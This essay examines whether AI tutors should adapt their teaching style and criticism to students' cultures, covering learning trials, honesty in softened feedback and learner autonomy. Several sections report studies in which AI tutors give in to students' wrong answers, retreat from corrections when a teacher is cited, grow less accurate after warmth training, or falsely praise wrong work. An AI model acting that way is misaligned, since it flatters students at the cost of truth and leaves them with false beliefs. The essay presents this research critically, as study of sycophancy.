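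In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared polished lectures with active classes in an introductory physics course at Harvard. They randomly assigned about 150 students to one or the other, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Both formats used the same handouts and problems, but in the active class students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them, while in the lecture the instructor presented the solutions. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

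A smooth lecture is easy to follow, and students may mistake this ease for understanding. Students who aren't used to active classes may also think their struggle means something is wrong. Only the second explanation involves familiarity, so even this experiment doesn't show that students prefer teaching because they are used to it. Littlewood's survey suggests that many students in Asia would like to be taught differently.

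*Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a pattern like Harvard's. In classes with a lot of group work, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had degrees, and experience may have made them better judges.

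With AI tutors, too, students' ratings only sometimes match how much they learn. The Socratic group in *Turning Errors into Successes* found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did, rated their own learning 0.52 standard deviations higher, and did learn more. But people who read explanations or talked to the tutor rated the feedback they got as more effective than people who saw only the correct answer did, even though they didn't reliably learn more. In the trial at 19 universities, exam scores rose with no detectable change in students' course evaluations.

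Teachers also differ in how they prefer to be taught. Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, gave 41 university instructors a chatbot to help them improve their teaching. One version asked short questions to make them reflect, and the other offered detailed suggestions and examples. Instructors engaged more with the questions but preferred the suggestions when they wanted guidance they could act on. Less experienced instructors who were optimistic about AI tended to favor the questions, while more experienced and cautious ones favored the suggestions.

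The two versions also ran on different models, a small Llama model for the questions and ChatGPT for the suggestions, so the instructors may partly have been judging the models. Nobody measured whether their teaching improved. Still, a tutor that considered only the instructors' profession would have missed a difference that asking about their experience might reveal.

### The missing experiment

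No trial described here shows whether students learn more from an AI tutor because it follows their country's teaching norms. The research on dialect and thinking aloud makes it plausible that some kinds of fit between tutor and student matter for some students. The trial in Sierra Leone shows that students can learn with a questioning tutor in a setting very different from the one its designers knew. A company may have other good reasons to localize its tutor's manner, but it can't yet claim that doing so improves learning.

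To test the claim, researchers would have to randomly assign students in each of several countries to a tutor that explains or one that asks questions, keeping the model, material and study time the same. Some weeks later, all the students would take a test without AI. The style that leads to higher scores should differ between countries if matching helps, and be the same in all of them if one method is best everywhere.

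Testing whether the effect of teaching style differs between two countries would take about 3,100 students if the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose each country tries the same two styles, with *n* students in each of the four groups, and scores are measured in standard deviations. Each group's average then has a variance of 1/*n*. The effect of style in one country minus its effect in the other combines four averages, so its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 2/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving 0.2 = 2.8 × 2/√*n* gives *n* = 784 students per group. The experiment would need more students if researchers assigned whole classrooms instead of individuals.

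A small experiment that found no difference would prove little. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI tutors with human ones, treated learning gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations. By that standard, the advantage of Socratic tutoring in the fence experiment would count as no difference.

Countries also differ in income, exams and much else, so differences in results between them might have nothing to do with norms. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each student beforehand how she expects a tutor to behave and how she would like it to behave. They could then check whether students whose tutor doesn't behave as they expected learn less than classmates whose tutor does. Since most of the variation in people's values lies within countries, this comparison may be more useful than the one between countries.

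They would also have to check that the "local" tutor teaches like a local teacher. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), expert tutors reviewed every message that Google's LearnLM drafted for 165 students and rewrote any they wouldn't have sent themselves. They approved 76.4% with almost no changes. If teachers in Lagos and Seoul reviewed the AI tutor's messages in the same way, their changes would show where its manner differed from their own.

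*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a study that uses part of this design. In a single course, the study would compare a tutor that withholds answers, a version that can explain, and no tutor, then test students without AI two weeks after the unit.

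## Is a tutor that softens its criticism still honest?

A company might soften its tutor's criticism to avoid humiliating students, whether or not they learn more. Human tutors do this too. Experts recommend that tutors avoid direct criticism and encourage students to find their own mistakes, according to *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025). But a tutor that softens too much can leave a student believing that a wrong answer is right, so whether a softer reply is honest depends on what it leads the student to believe.

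### Five ways to soften

Suppose again that a student writes 48 + 27 = 65. The tutor could adapt its reply in five ways.

| Adaptation | What the tutor might write | What the student may believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | "Not quite. The total should be 10 higher." | Her answer is wrong |
| Changed order or emphasis | "Your units are right. The tens aren't, so 65 is wrong." | Her answer is wrong, but most of her method is fine |
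| Omission | "Your units are right." | Her whole answer may be right |
| False praise | "Excellent work! Now let's fix the tens." | Her answer is wrong, but her work is excellent |
| Endorsing a teacher's error | "If your teacher got 65, then it's 65." | Her answer is right |

Changing the wording is honest as long as she still learns that 65 is wrong. Praising the units first is also honest, because the praise is true and the correction follows. Emphasis is more doubtful when it changes how serious a student thinks the fault is. A tutor could spend four sentences on the neat graphs in a lab report and half a sentence on the fact that the student measured the wrong quantity. Every sentence would be true, but the student might hand in the report almost unchanged.

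People can also reasonably disagree about what a tutor may leave out. A Socratic tutor holds back the answer for a while, and a writing tutor may ignore spelling to discuss the argument. Neither misleads a student who knows what the tutor is leaving out. But if a student asks about her whole sum and hears only that the units are right, she will probably assume the tens are right too.

A tutor is dishonest when it gives false praise or endorses an error. Calling a wrong sum excellent misdescribes the student's work, even if a correction follows, and agreeing with a teacher's wrong total gives the student a false belief about arithmetic. The tutor can honestly follow a teacher's convention, such as counting 0 as a natural number, if it mentions that some books use a different one.

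*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists some less obvious ways a model can give in, such as matching its confidence to the user's instead of to the evidence, or hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. A tutor would be hedging in this way if it told the physics student that opinions differ on whether heavier balls land first in a vacuum, to spare her absent teacher.

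Tests for sycophancy may not catch every tutor that hides students' mistakes. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the model moves towards it, and the model sacrifices its independent judgment. A tutor that hid mistakes from every student in one country because of a country setting wouldn't meet this definition, since the students gave no such cue, but it would misinform them just as badly.

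### The same words, different news

The best argument for adapting a tutor's wording is that one student can take a blunt comment to mean "fix this step" while another takes the same words to mean "you have no talent". A student interprets a phrase according to when her teachers use it.

In two hypothetical classrooms, 20 of every 100 mistakes are serious and 80 are small slips. One teacher says a flat "That's wrong" after 90% of each kind. The other says it after 90% of serious mistakes but only 10% of slips, and softens the criticism of the rest.

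- blunt classroom: 18 serious mistakes and 72 slips get a flat "That's wrong", so 18 ÷ 90 = 20% of them are serious
- gentle classroom: 18 serious mistakes and 8 slips get it, so 18 ÷ 26 = 69% are serious

If an AI tutor says "That's wrong" to a student from each classroom, the first learns nothing about how serious her mistake is. The second has good reason to think she is in trouble, even if she only forgot to carry the 1. The students therefore get different information from the same words, and a tutor that softens its reply to the second may inform her more accurately.

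The argument supports adapting to a student's classroom more than to her country, since teachers in the same country differ. It is also weaker if the tutor says outright how serious a mistake is, as in "65 is wrong, but it's a small slip. You forgot to carry the 1." Students from both classrooms can understand that. They may also get used to a tutor's manner after a few weeks, as they do with a new teacher.

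### Who misses the hint?

Weak students are probably the most likely to miss a hint. To understand "It's easy to lose the 1 when 8 and 7 make 15", a student has to remember how carrying works and apply it to her own sum. A student who can do that may hardly need the hint, while one who can't may read it as general advice and leave her answer as 65.

None of the studies described here tested whether weak students miss more hints. The nearest evidence is that AI judges often misread soft replies. Kasneci and Kasneci had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each tutor had abandoned its correction under pressure. GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of its own replies that the final scoring counted as failures, and 200 of Claude's 210. When the two judges disagreed, human reviewers found a failure in 520 of 530 cases. They also found failures in 10 of 98 replies that both judges had passed. The AI judges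 made these mistakes even with the whole dialogue and a scoring guide, so a student who doesn't know the right answer could easily make them too.

Students also find it hard to notice when feedback calls a wrong answer right, probably because a student who is told she is right has little reason to check. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research in which such feedback harmed students, who found these errors harder to detect than other errors in feedback.

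### A test for both sides

People who favor gentle criticism and those who favor blunt criticism could settle many of their disputes by checking whether the student comes away knowing if her answer is right and how serious any fault is.

A researcher could ask the student who answered 65 both questions in private and compare her answers with an experienced teacher's assessment. She passes if she knows that her total is wrong and that she only has to fix the carrying. The tutor was too soft if she thinks 65 is right, and probably too harsh if she thinks she can't add. The researcher should report the results for weak students separately, since a good average could hide their confusion.

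The test should come at the end of the exchange, so that a Socratic tutor has time to lead the student to her mistake. If the student might leave before then, the tutor should tell her near the start that something in her answer needs fixing, even if it doesn't yet say what.

A tutor can help a student understand what is wrong with her sum and still be dishonest. To comfort her, it could make up a claim that most of her classmates made the same mistake, leaving her with a false belief about her class. The tutor must therefore also avoid false statements. If she still misunderstands her sum, that doesn't prove the tutor was dishonest, because its reply may have been clear and she may not have read it. We usually call people dishonest when they try to mislead, and it is hard to say whether a language model tries to do anything. It is easier to judge the company that provides the tutor. If the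 company knows that a third of students misunderstand the tutor's hints and changes nothing, it can't defend itself by pointing out that each hint was true.

### Modest lies in China and Canada

A defender of softer tutors might reply that some cultures care less about truth when it conflicts with good manners. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Kang Lee and colleagues, in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling* (1997). They presented four short stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11. In two, a child deliberately did something good, and in the other two, something bad. When a teacher asked who had done it, the child either lied or told the truth. The participants then judged the child's answer.

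Chinese and Canadian children both disapproved of lying about a bad deed, but they differed about good deeds. Canadian children of all ages approved of a child who admitted to a good deed and disapproved of one who denied it. Older Chinese children thought better of the denial and less well of the admission than younger ones did. A later study found the same pattern in Taiwan as on the mainland, despite their different schools and politics, and attributed it to children's growing awareness that they should be modest. Most children in that study still called false statements lies.

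Adults from different cultures may disagree about what counts as a lie. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found in *Chinese and Canadian Adults’ Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling* that Canadian adults classed hiding one's own good deed by denying it as a lie, while Chinese adults did not. If Chinese adults don't see this as a lie, their tolerance of it doesn't show that they tolerate lying.

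A recent follow-up suggests that Chinese people still put a high value on honesty when it conflicts with modesty. Ma, Chen and Yik (2026), in *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, told 97 Chinese children and 49 adults about two people who each got two of four questions right on a test that their classmates had failed completely. One reported the result truthfully, and the other falsely claimed to have got everything wrong. Asked to choose between the two, participants overall judged the truth-teller warmer and more competent. They also preferred to learn the names of new objects from the truth-teller, by odds of about 2.6 to 1.

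These preferences were weaker among participants who recognized the liar as more modest. When Ma and colleagues asked directly who deserved more praise, 69% of the children but only 51% of the adults chose the truth-teller. In a second sample, neither group's answers to that question differed reliably from an even split. So these participants excuse some lies told out of modesty, but they still care about the truth, especially when they choose whom to learn from.

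All these studies are about people who hide their own good deeds or successes. A child who denies tidying the classroom mainly gives up credit for it, but when a tutor politely hides a student's mistake, the student suffers for it, perhaps in the exam. The research might justify a tutor that talks modestly about its own abilities, but it has very little bearing on concealing other people's errors.

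White lies about other people's work are a closer comparison. *Cultural Differences in Children's White Lie-Telling Behaviour* tested 4- and 5-year-olds in situations that tempted them to be polite instead of truthful, including rating art. Anglo Canadian, Chinese Canadian and Russian Canadian children were about equally likely to tell a white lie. The children were very young and all lived in Canada, so the result can't rule out differences between countries, but it doesn't support the idea that Chinese families raise children to flatter.

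### When a student cites her teacher

Models already give in to students too often, even without instructions to respect local manners. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and, in some conditions, added a student's guess. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right guess raised it by about as much. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, switched 18.8% of its answers to ones the student had mentioned, compared with 6.2% for the full GPT-4.1.

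A student who guesses correctly gets a more accurate tutor than one who guesses wrong, which, as Arvin points out, is unfair to weaker students. The models tested had to reply with a single letter, though, and they are now old. A current tutor that works through the problem before answering would probably do better.

Students can also put pressure on a tutor by citing a teacher or their notes. In Kasneci and Kasneci's test, GPT-5.2 gave way to students who cited their notes in 28 of 126 physics dialogues (22%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23 of 125 (18%). Across all subjects, GPT-5.2 gave way to cited notes about as often when the student had first stated her view tentatively (17.1% of dialogues) as when she had stated it firmly (16.3%).

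Researchers disagree about whether more senior authorities influence language models more. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave three small open models medical exam questions with the same wrong hint, attributed to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The physician's hint reduced accuracy the most. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' claims to expertise made no difference, while "I believe" swayed models more than "they believe". Both results may be right, because deferring to a source is different from agreeing with the user, as *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues. A student who reports her teacher's view without adopting it might therefore get a different answer than if she said she agreed with it.

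In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five open models gave in more often to several authorities than to one, and more often when the authority's claim came after the question than before it. A student who ends her message with "my teacher and the textbook both say so" may be putting more pressure on the tutor than she realizes.

A tutor can take a teacher's objection seriously without giving in. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a test in which the user tells the model that a teaching assistant found something wrong with her results, but doesn't say what. The researchers record whether the model changes its verdict, moves the supposed fault somewhere else, or asks for the teaching assistant's evidence. Asking for evidence is respectful, and it is sensible because the teaching assistant may have noticed a real problem.

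Developers would need to repeat such tests in every language their tutor uses. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of how often a model agrees with a user in one language but not in any of the others. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model that can give the right answer but defers to the user from one whose answers are too unstable to hold up under pressure. Changing how a tutor phrases disagreement won't fix the second problem, which requires more reliable knowledge of the subject in that language.

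### A warmer tone can bring more errors

Changing a model's tone can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief.

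Most of the models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math, so they hadn't simply forgotten things. Training on cold, direct replies didn't cause the same consistent loss, so the warmth was probably responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when they write warmly, and that models learn the two together. A company that trained a gentler tutor for one country could therefore accidentally make it less truthful.

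Students may not notice when a tutor agrees with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with little experience of machine learning to repair two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot agreed with their misconceptions and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and students rated both about equally helpful and enjoyable.

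The experiment was small, and the researchers had instructed the agreeable chatbot to be sycophantic, so it shows what extreme agreement can do but not how common such agreement is. Encouragingly, students enjoyed the correcting chatbot just as much, so at least for them, a tutor didn't have to hide mistakes to be pleasant.

### Does OpenAI's rule cover praise and emphasis?

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI commits to the principle that localization "may affect language or tone" but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The commitment covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT.

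The rule works well in the clearest cases. A tutor may write "not quite" in one country and "that's wrong" in another, but it may not tell students in either country that 65 is right. The rule is harder to apply to teaching methods. Asking a question instead of explaining changes more than tone, but it doesn't change any facts, so the rule seems to allow it as long as the student eventually learns what was wrong.

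Praise can be tone or substance. "Thanks for showing your working" makes almost no claim about the quality of the work, while "Your units are right" makes one that the tutor can check. "Great idea" is harder to classify. The correcting chatbot in Bo and colleagues' experiment used it in a sample reply just before correcting a misconception. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), AI feedback on exams also began with "Good work" even when the answer was not correct.

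Students whose teachers open every comment with "Good work" may learn to treat it as little more than tone, much as nobody takes "Dear" at the start of a business letter as affection. A student whose teachers rarely praise anyone may take the same words as a real assessment and think her answer was nearly perfect. The American teachers in Robin Alexander's study praised freely, so a tutor with American habits could mislead students who are used to less praise unless someone adapts it. Cutting the praise for those students would make the tutor more honest.

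*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats excessive praise and agreement with false claims as separate behaviors. A tutor can therefore pass a test for agreeing with false claims and still praise students too much. OpenAI has at times treated praise as more than a matter of style. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, it asked for a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". Mowshowitz similarly objected that OpenAI, in its October 2026 revision, had removed passages on kindness and love of humanity as "style guidance" when they were more than style.

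The rule's word "balance" covers emphasis. OpenAI probably had contested public questions in mind, but the word fits feedback too. A tutor that buries a fatal flaw in a lab report under four compliments changes the balance of facts without stating anything false. A workable reading is that praise and emphasis count as tone until they change what the student believes about whether her answer is right or how serious the fault is.

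OpenAI promises to tell users when it removes content because of a country's laws, but it makes no comparable promise about mistakes that a tutor leaves unmentioned to be polite. A student can't ask about these omissions if she doesn't know about them.

### Three replies about the falling ball

The physics student says her teacher told her that a heavier ball lands first, even in a vacuum. She wants only the answer to write on tomorrow's test. The tutor could reply in three ways.

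| Reply | What the tutor might write |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "Your teacher is wrong. In a vacuum, both balls land together." |
| Deferential and honest | "In a vacuum, both balls land together, so that's the correct answer. Your teacher's rule does work for two balls of the same size falling through air, and he may have meant that. You could ask him before the test whether to ignore air resistance." |
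| Deferential and false | "Your teacher knows this subject well, so go with what he taught you. The heavier ball lands first." |

After the blunt reply, the student knows that "the heavier ball" is the wrong answer, but she doesn't know how serious her teacher's mistake is. She might conclude that he doesn't understand physics, or that heavier balls never land first. The bluntness also makes the reply slightly less accurate. The tutor claims more than it knows, since the teacher may have been talking about balls in air.

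The deferential and honest reply passes both parts of the test if she reads it carefully. She learns the right answer and that her teacher's rule holds in air but fails in a vacuum. If she skims the reply, she may remember only that the rule works. The tutor reduces this risk by putting the correct answer first. A researcher could check whether she understood by asking which ball lands first in a vacuum, and then which lands first in air.

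The deferential and false reply fails completely, because the student goes on believing the wrong answer and doesn't suspect a mistake. It would still fail without its last sentence, because she would come away with the same false belief. Kasneci and Kasneci's scoring guide also counts advice to follow the instructor "for your class" as a failure when the tutor uses it to retreat from a correction.

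The honest reply could also warn her that her teacher may mark "together" as wrong. She can weigh that prediction separately from the physics. If she then writes "the heavier ball" to get the mark, she will know it is false, and the tutor won't have deceived her.

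## Does following deferential norms limit a learner's autonomy?

A tutor could answer the physics student honestly and politely every evening and still leave her dependent on it for answers. Learner autonomy can mean either a student's current say over how she is taught or her later ability to judge for herself, and a tutor can serve one at the expense of the other.

### When a student wants to be told

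Suppose a student asks how to solve an equation and adds that she doesn't want any questions. A tutor that explains the method respects her choice about how she is taught, while one that asks her a question anyway overrides that choice for the sake of what she may be able to do next year. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. Because she asked for an explanation, guiding her with questions is more paternalistic here than lecturing, even though people often associate Socratic guidance with freedom of thought.

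Paternalism towards a ten-year-old is ordinary, since schools don't ask children whether they want to learn fractions. It is harder to defend when the student is a 30-year-old nurse studying after a shift who knows that worked examples suit her. Paternalism also needs a real benefit to justify it, and the trials support making students attempt a problem first better than they support refusing to explain. The nurse can switch off ChatGPT's study mode with one click, so she can still choose how she is taught, but she would lose that choice if a school removed the switch.

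Deferential norms can also affect the two kinds of autonomy differently. A student who wants an authoritative tutor gets what she wants, but she may get less practice at checking what she hears. If the tutor assumes a student is deferential because of her country when she would rather argue, she could miss out on both that practice and the kind of teaching she prefers.

### Whose choice motivates a child?

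Two experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999 did much to shape the dispute over whether choice matters equally to everyone. *Indecision-Making* (Postrel, 2010) describes the first, which took place in San Francisco's Japantown. Half of the children in it were Anglo American, and the other half had Japanese or Chinese immigrant parents and spoke their parents' language at home.

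A researcher called Ms. Smith showed each child six piles of word puzzles and six colored pens. A third of the children chose a pile and a pen for themselves, and Ms. Smith chose for another third. She told the rest that their mothers had chosen. In fact, each child in the last two groups got the same pile and pen as the most recent child who had chosen freely, so all three groups worked on the same material.

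The Anglo American children solved the most puzzles when they chose for themselves. Iyengar said in a 2010 talk that they solved about two and a half times as many as when someone else chose. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. *Cultural Differences in Decision Making* (Roberto, 2010) quotes a passage from Iyengar's book that says they solved 30% more puzzles than those who chose for themselves. Both groups reacted badly when Ms. Smith chose.

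In the second experiment, fifth graders played a computer game that taught math and involved trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001), in *What Drives Whom?*, report that Asian American children were most motivated and learned the most when their classmates made these choices, less when they chose for themselves, and least when third graders at a rival school chose. European American children did best when they chose for themselves.

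Hernandez and Iyengar attribute the difference to where people feel action starts. In their theory, people from cultures that stress independence want to initiate action themselves, while people from interdependent cultures can be equally motivated by what their group decides. They admit the theory is biased because it assumes that people in interdependent cultures don't seek personal control.

In the experiments, Asian American children accepted direction from their mothers and classmates but not from Ms. Smith, an unfamiliar adult, so the results don't show that these children like authority. An AI tutor that takes charge of a lesson to suit them may seem more like Ms. Smith than like their mothers. A tutor that followed a plan from the child's own teacher might do better, if the child likes that teacher.

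All of the children lived in the United States, so the results may not describe children in Tokyo or Beijing. The study may also exaggerate the benefit of choosing, because children who chose got a puzzle they liked, while children without a choice got one that somebody else had liked. This flaw can't explain why Asian American children did better when they thought their mothers had chosen.

Choice does seem to help in general. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that it increased intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake), effort and performance. Choices unrelated to the lesson's content helped motivation more than choices between activities. A tutor could therefore let a student pick the theme of her word problems, even if her teacher has decided what she must practise.

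### Choosing and endorsing

Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats autonomy as a universal human need, along with competence and good relationships. In this theory, a person acts autonomously if she endorses what she does, even if someone else suggested it. A student who practises fractions because her teacher told her to is autonomous if she agrees that they matter. Letting her choose one of three exercises wouldn't make her autonomous if she considered them all pointless.

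Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this distinction with Chinese children in Hong Kong. The first study asked 56 children whether they or their mothers had chosen their after-school course. In two experiments, children searched for hidden words in a grid of Chinese characters after either choosing the theme themselves or hearing that their mother or homeroom teacher had chosen it. The final study asked 99 students why they did their schoolwork.

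Unlike the Asian American children in San Francisco, these children were more motivated, on average, when they chose for themselves. But the effect depended on how close they felt to the adult. The table shows how strongly choice or endorsement was linked to motivation, where 0 means no link. "Low" and "high" closeness are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Study | Low closeness | Average closeness | High closeness |
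|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice or mother's, after-school course | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Own choice or mother's, word puzzle | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Own choice or teacher's, word puzzle | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Endorsing one's schoolwork | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Children who felt close to the adult were about as motivated when the adult chose for them as when they chose for themselves. Greater endorsement was associated with greater motivation, regardless of how close students were to the teacher.

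To measure endorsement, Bao and Lam had students rate reasons for working from 1 to 6 and combined the ratings:

endorsement = 2 × (enjoyment) + (thinking the work matters) − (protecting self-esteem) − 2 × (outside pressure)

Suppose two students both do the homework their teacher sets. One rates the four reasons 2, 3, 4 and 5, so her score is 4 + 3 − 4 − 10 = −7. The other rates them 4, 6, 2 and 2, so his score is 8 + 6 − 2 − 4 = 8. A teacher who saw only their obedience, or a tutor that saw only their finished work, couldn't detect this difference.

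The performance results are less favorable to deference. Children found 16.1 words when they chose the theme and 13.5 when they thought their mothers had chosen it. In the experiment with teachers, the figures were 16.7 and 12.8. Closeness to the adult didn't reliably reduce the advantage of choosing for themselves. A child may therefore do better when she chooses, even if she is content with her teacher's choice.

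However, each experiment compared only two classes, one with a choice and one without, so the results may partly reflect other differences between the classes. The children without a choice were also told that other students had chosen for themselves, which may have annoyed them. Every child was Chinese, so the studies can't show whether closeness matters less to children elsewhere.

### How universal is the need?

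Larger reviews support the claim that autonomy matters outside the West. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017) compared studies from the United States and East Asia and found that in both regions, people who felt more autonomous tended to report greater well-being. In a meta-analysis on young people, Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that the link between autonomy and well-being was stronger in more collectivistic countries, but the link between autonomy and ill-being was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe.

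The largest of these reviews, by Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024), covers 881 samples and 443,556 people. It examines how people such as teachers and managers support someone's autonomy, competence and relationships. The effects were mostly stable across cultures. Support for autonomy was more strongly associated with autonomous motivation in less individualistic cultures, where one would expect a weaker association if autonomy were a Western preference.

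These are correlations, mostly between self-reports, and people who are already happy may feel freer. Many of the researchers work within the theory, and Ryan helped found it. Bradshaw and Duinevel (2024), who reviewed research on parenting, acknowledge that psychologists still debate whether autonomy is a basic need in every culture. Even so, the reviews make it difficult to argue that students in Asia don't need autonomy, if autonomy means endorsing what they do.

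These findings give much less support to the idea that every student wants to make her own choices. Most of Iyengar and Lepper's results could be compatible with all of them, because a child can endorse a choice her mother makes for her. A tutor can likewise give firm directions without reducing this kind of autonomy if it gives a reason the student accepts, such as "Let's fix the units first, because the tens depend on them."

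Asking students what they want is still sensible, but their answers may mean different things. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies in which middle-class Indians were less likely than North Americans to base their choices on personal preferences. A student in Delhi who tells a tutor she wants explanations may be giving the answer she thinks a good student should give. Social class matters within countries too. *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2010) argues that working-class Americans more often learn to see good actions as those that adjust to other people. A tutor could let students try both styles before asking, so they can compare them.

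Students can want to please a teacher and also be interested in the subject. Bao and Lam cite results from Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005), *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivational Orientations in the Classroom*, showing that the correlation between these motives was −0.14 among Caucasian students and 0.15 among Chinese students. Both correlations are weak, each accounting for only about 2% of the variance, so in either group many students who want to please their teachers are also interested in the subject, and many aren't.

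### The right to an open future

A student may endorse deference only because she has never known anything else, and the psychological research can't settle whether that is acceptable. One answer comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can use them. A baby can't walk down the street yet, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her future right to do so. Similarly, Feinberg argued, adults shouldn't close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them.

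By this argument, a tutor could wrong a child even if she is happy with it. If the tutor told her for ten years to trust whatever her teachers said, she could reach adulthood without learning how to check a claim. Deference on one evening before a test matters much less. In some schools deference may even keep her future open, because a student who offends the teacher marking her work may lose a place at university.

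Claudia Mills, another American philosopher, objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every future open. A child who spends her evenings practising the violin gives up the chance to become a gymnast. Similarly, a child who learns to question everything may later find it hard to live in a community that depends on trust. Feinberg's argument therefore works better as a demand for minimum skills, such as reading, calculating and testing a claim, than as a demand to keep as many options open as possible.

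Harry Brighouse, a philosopher of education, defends roughly this minimum in *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000). Some children find that the way of life they were raised in doesn't suit them, and they can't find a better one unless they have learned to evaluate alternatives. Brighouse distinguishes education that facilitates autonomy, by teaching these skills, from education that promotes it, by encouraging students to use them. A tutor that facilitates autonomy would show the physics student how to test her teacher's claim without urging her to challenge him in class.

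This is probably the best of these positions for a tutor that works in many countries, because it protects a student's ability to judge without telling her how to treat her elders. Its weakness is that students learn to evaluate claims through practice, which the tutor has to require at least sometimes and which may change their attitudes as well as their skills. Practising on anonymous claims, or on the tutor's own, would reduce the conflict with a student's teacher.

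Eamonn Callan goes further in *Creating Citizens* (1997) and argues that children have a right not to become servile. For Callan, an adult is servile if her upbringing has so limited her thinking that she will always defer to someone else's will. Respectful children aren't servile if they could come to disagree. By this standard too, the false reply about the falling ball is worse than the honest, deferential one, because it gives the student no way to discover that she has a reason to disagree.

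### Parents and communities

Parents may object that a company shouldn't teach their child to question them. The political theorist William Galston gave a liberal defense of this objection in *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), arguing that a liberal state should protect different ways of life, including those that don't value self-examination, instead of promoting personal autonomy as an ideal for everyone. But he also held that people must be able to leave their communities, which requires them to know about alternatives and be able to assess them. Even on his view, it would be hard to justify a tutor that hides from a student that other people disagree with her teacher.

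In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let parents from the Amish, a traditional Christian community, take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had relied on the parents' wishes without hearing from all the children. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut.

Parents from the same country also disagree about how children should behave. Suizzo (2006) surveyed 310 parents of preschoolers from four American ethnic groups. European Americans valued conformity least, while African Americans valued autonomy as much as European Americans did. More educated parents tended to value conformity less, except among Asian Americans, where they valued it more. A tutor designed to follow the values of parents in the United States would therefore have to favor some parents' values over others.

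### Autonomy among other people

Feminist philosophers have criticized the idea that an autonomous person must be self-sufficient. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) sets out the alternative, in which people develop and use autonomy through their relationships. On this view, trusting a teacher who takes her ideas seriously may help a student judge for herself. Good relationships with her teachers could matter more to her independence than having a tutor that always asks for her opinion.

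Philosophers disagree about whether endorsing one's way of life is enough for autonomy. Some think that a person is autonomous if she would still accept her way of life after reflecting on it freely. Others, such as Marina Oshana, argue that someone under another person's control is not autonomous even if she welcomes that control. A deferential student whose teacher punished every objection could be autonomous on the first view but not on the second. An AI tutor can help her reflect on her deference, but it can't make it safer for her to object in class.

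Confucian philosophers draw a similar distinction between choosing and endorsing. Joseph Chan, in *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism* (2002), argues that in Confucian ethics, people should accept morality willingly and reflect on it, but they don't each create their own. Bao and Lam cite Confucius's remark that at 70 he could follow his heart's wishes without breaking any norms (*Analects* 2.4). It took him until old age to make the norms his own, so the ideal may require a long period in which a student follows rules she doesn't yet fully understand.

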